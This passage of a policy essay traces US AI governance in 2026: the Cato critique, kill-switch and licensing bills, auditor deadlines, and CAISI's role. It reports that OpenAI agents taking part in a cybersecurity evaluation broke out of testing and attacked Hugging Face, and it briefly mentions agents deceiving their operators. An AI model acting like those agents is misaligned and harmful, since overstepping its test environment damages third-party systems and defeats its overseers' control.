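Cato calls the 2026 arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse in some ways than an FDA for AI, which it also opposes. The FDA must follow a known procedure and give technical reasons, and Congress can oversee it. Under the new arrangement, companies do not know what standard a model must meet and have no obvious way to appeal. Officials can choose among several legal tools, such as export controls and supply-chain risk designations, and could use them against a company they dislike. Cato wants Congress to replace the arrangement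 with clear rules that cover only significant risks.

Under the June order, the tests that decide whether a model is covered are classified, which supports the complaint about secrecy. Officials may have a good reason, because publishing the hacking tests could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. But that does not explain why the government could not publish its reasons for acting against Fable.

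Cato also argues, less convincingly, that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. By Cato's own account, however, Anthropic had cooperated, so the episode suggests instead that passing a test gave a company no protection. That is perhaps a worse defect for a testing body, because it would give developers less reason to take CAISI's tests seriously.

"Licensing" also describes the GPT-5.6 case better than the Fable case. If the reports are right, the company waited for the government before releasing GPT-5.6, whereas Fable's removal was more like a recall. Still, people who want much stricter rules describe the arrangement in similar terms. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet*, a newsletter from the AI publication Transformer, that a proposed licensing law would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

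The FDA of the 1950s also relied on informal pressure and unclear rules, but drug companies dealt repeatedly with the same reviewers and could learn what they wanted. An AI company in 2026 had to guess what a small group in the White House would accept, and that could change with its members.

### The July break-in

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

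Within days, on July 23, a bipartisan group of members of Congress led by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed a "kill switch" law. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) connects the bill directly to the break-in. The disaster explanation predicts this kind of response, although the damage was to computer systems and nobody is known to have died.

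Advocates of regulation continued to cite the incident that autumn. On September 16 a coalition of campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders that "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts required a strong response. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. Senate negotiators were by then discussing a power to block unsafe models, but their draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

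Unlike the Department of Agriculture after the elixir deaths, CAISI seems to have had no part in explaining the July break-in to the public. METR supplied an outside account of the incident, and campaigners and legislators decided what it showed. If CAISI's officials tried to use the incident to gain more authority, they did so quietly.

A conventional veto over releases would not have prevented the break-in, because the agents were still in testing. The most relevant powers cover a company's own use of its models. The break-in showed that Carpenter and Ezell's worry about unreleased models was a practical one.

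### The Super Intelligence Force, auditors and the California suit

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members were to include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The force was to consult the companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

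The announcement again put a security official in charge. Hashim and colleagues report that by early December the force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The deadline gives private auditors a role they previously had only when a company invited them. But the companies hire the auditors, so an auditor's independence may depend on how much it needs the next contract. It is also uncertain whether the deadline is legally binding, since Congress has not passed a law requiring such audits, though a company might comply without challenging it because of what happened to Fable.

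By then, security agencies had become involved in research as well as releases. While testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in widely used cryptography and told the government first. The NSA then urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to upgrade immediately. The New York Times reported that the agency had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, but the companies announced no pause in their joint statement of December 5.

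States can sue AI developers, though a lawsuit cannot hold back a model before it does harm. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If California wins, other developers will have to consider whether their own safeguards would satisfy a court, and the state will have influenced safety standards without a testing body.

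Illinois lawmakers had also passed a frontier AI safety bill, SB 315, in May, before the break-in and while the White House was still renegotiating its order, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

### From the June draft to the December bills

In early June, before the July incident, Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan published a detailed draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have made CAISI the lead administrator of a federal safety system, with $100 million a year for three years, according to an explanation from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the draft would also have blocked for three years state laws on developing frontier models. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework yet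 proposed for frontier AI safety, but harmful overall as written because of its effect on state laws.

On July 23, the same day as the kill switch proposal, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of that draft as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, describes the seven weeks between the draft and the bill as impressively fast. CAISI lost its leading role during that time. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) assigns the powers to make rules, receive incident reports and license auditors to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and does not mention CAISI. The sponsors may have left the center to the separate bill that the Science Committee had approved in June. But if legislators had thought CAISI's expertise essential, they would probably have kept it in the text.

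Trahan has since revised the bill, and two competing proposals appeared in early December. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The other proposal is the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California. None of the three is law, and the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to start again in the next one.

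| | SAFE AI | MONITOR | FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Private verification organizations | Private verification organizations |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary | The government, whose approval a developer needs before release | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order (July text) |
| When powers begin | Emergency orders almost immediately, most other measures after 18 months | No date reported | Main rules due within 180 days (July text) |
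| Party support | Both parties | Democratic sponsor | Both parties in July, no Republican formally on the revised bill |

MONITOR comes closest to the FDA's position after 1962, except that it relies on private organizations for testing. Its success would probably depend on how well officials could check what those testers told them.

FRONTIER would give the government a power more like recall. Under the July text, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier with access to their records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final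 order after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

Such a system would meet several of Cato's objections. Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds. The White House could no longer use export controls to do so, although it might still claim a different reason for using them.

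The July text also has a large gap, because it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the 2026 Claude models did not reach that threshold. The Under Secretary could raise it, but the text does not mention lowering it. A developer could therefore build one of the world's most capable models without it counting as a frontier model under the law.

SAFE AI would give CAISI much more power than the other two bills would. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, and models would have to meet federal safety standards. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew and to keep a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. They consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three bills but think 18 months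 is far too long to wait for most of it. One practical reason for a delay is that CAISI could not, on its present budget, place evaluators in every frontier company next month.

The July incidents helped SAFE AI's sponsors make their case. When they released an outline of the bill on November 19, Jacobs argued that companies were writing their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill's tests before internal use fit that kind of incident, as does its rule making developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. Independent verification, however, was already in the June draft. As in 1962, a public shock seems to have strengthened proposals that legislators were already working on for other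 reasons.

The bills' treatment of state laws also changed. The June draft, the July version of FRONTIER and the Senate negotiators' September draft would all have overridden some state AI laws, but none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. The campaign groups had asked for this in September, so organized interests may have contributed to the change, along with the summer's incidents.

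### Whether CAISI's standing affected the choices

The best evidence that CAISI's reputation mattered comes from Congress. The June draft put CAISI in charge, the Science Committee backed the center unanimously, and SAFE AI would turn it into a regulator. Developers have also been willing to let it test their models, which they might not do if they thought its staff incompetent.

But legislators' public arguments were mostly about what the center should do in future. Obernolte said it would have too many responsibilities for $20 million a year. He did not point to a dangerous model CAISI had caught or a company it had persuaded to wait. Kefauver could tell the Senate about Kelsey, but CAISI's supporters have no comparable story, or at least none they can tell without revealing a company's secrets.

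Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 7 shows that the choice of who tests AI models may depend little on CAISI's record. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would have NIST set safety standards and have the government and outside groups test models continuously. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), an aide said that work on biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while a third-party tester might be better at judging whether agents deceive their operators. The aide's argument rests on expertise, but neither example depends on anything CAISI has shown it can do.

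The pattern may also have arisen because lawmakers and the president each favored bodies they already worked with. The House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee both oversee NIST, so their members write bills that give work to NIST or its parent department. The president relies on intelligence and security officials and gave the work to them. A strong reputation might have overcome this preference, as the FDA's perhaps did when the vaccine regulator lost its independence in 1972, but CAISI's did not in 2026.

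The Fable episode could still change this assessment. If the officials who assured Anthropic that the model was safe were from CAISI, the White House overruled its own testing body based on what a private company told it. If they were from elsewhere, the government made its most forceful decision about an AI model without needing CAISI's opinion.
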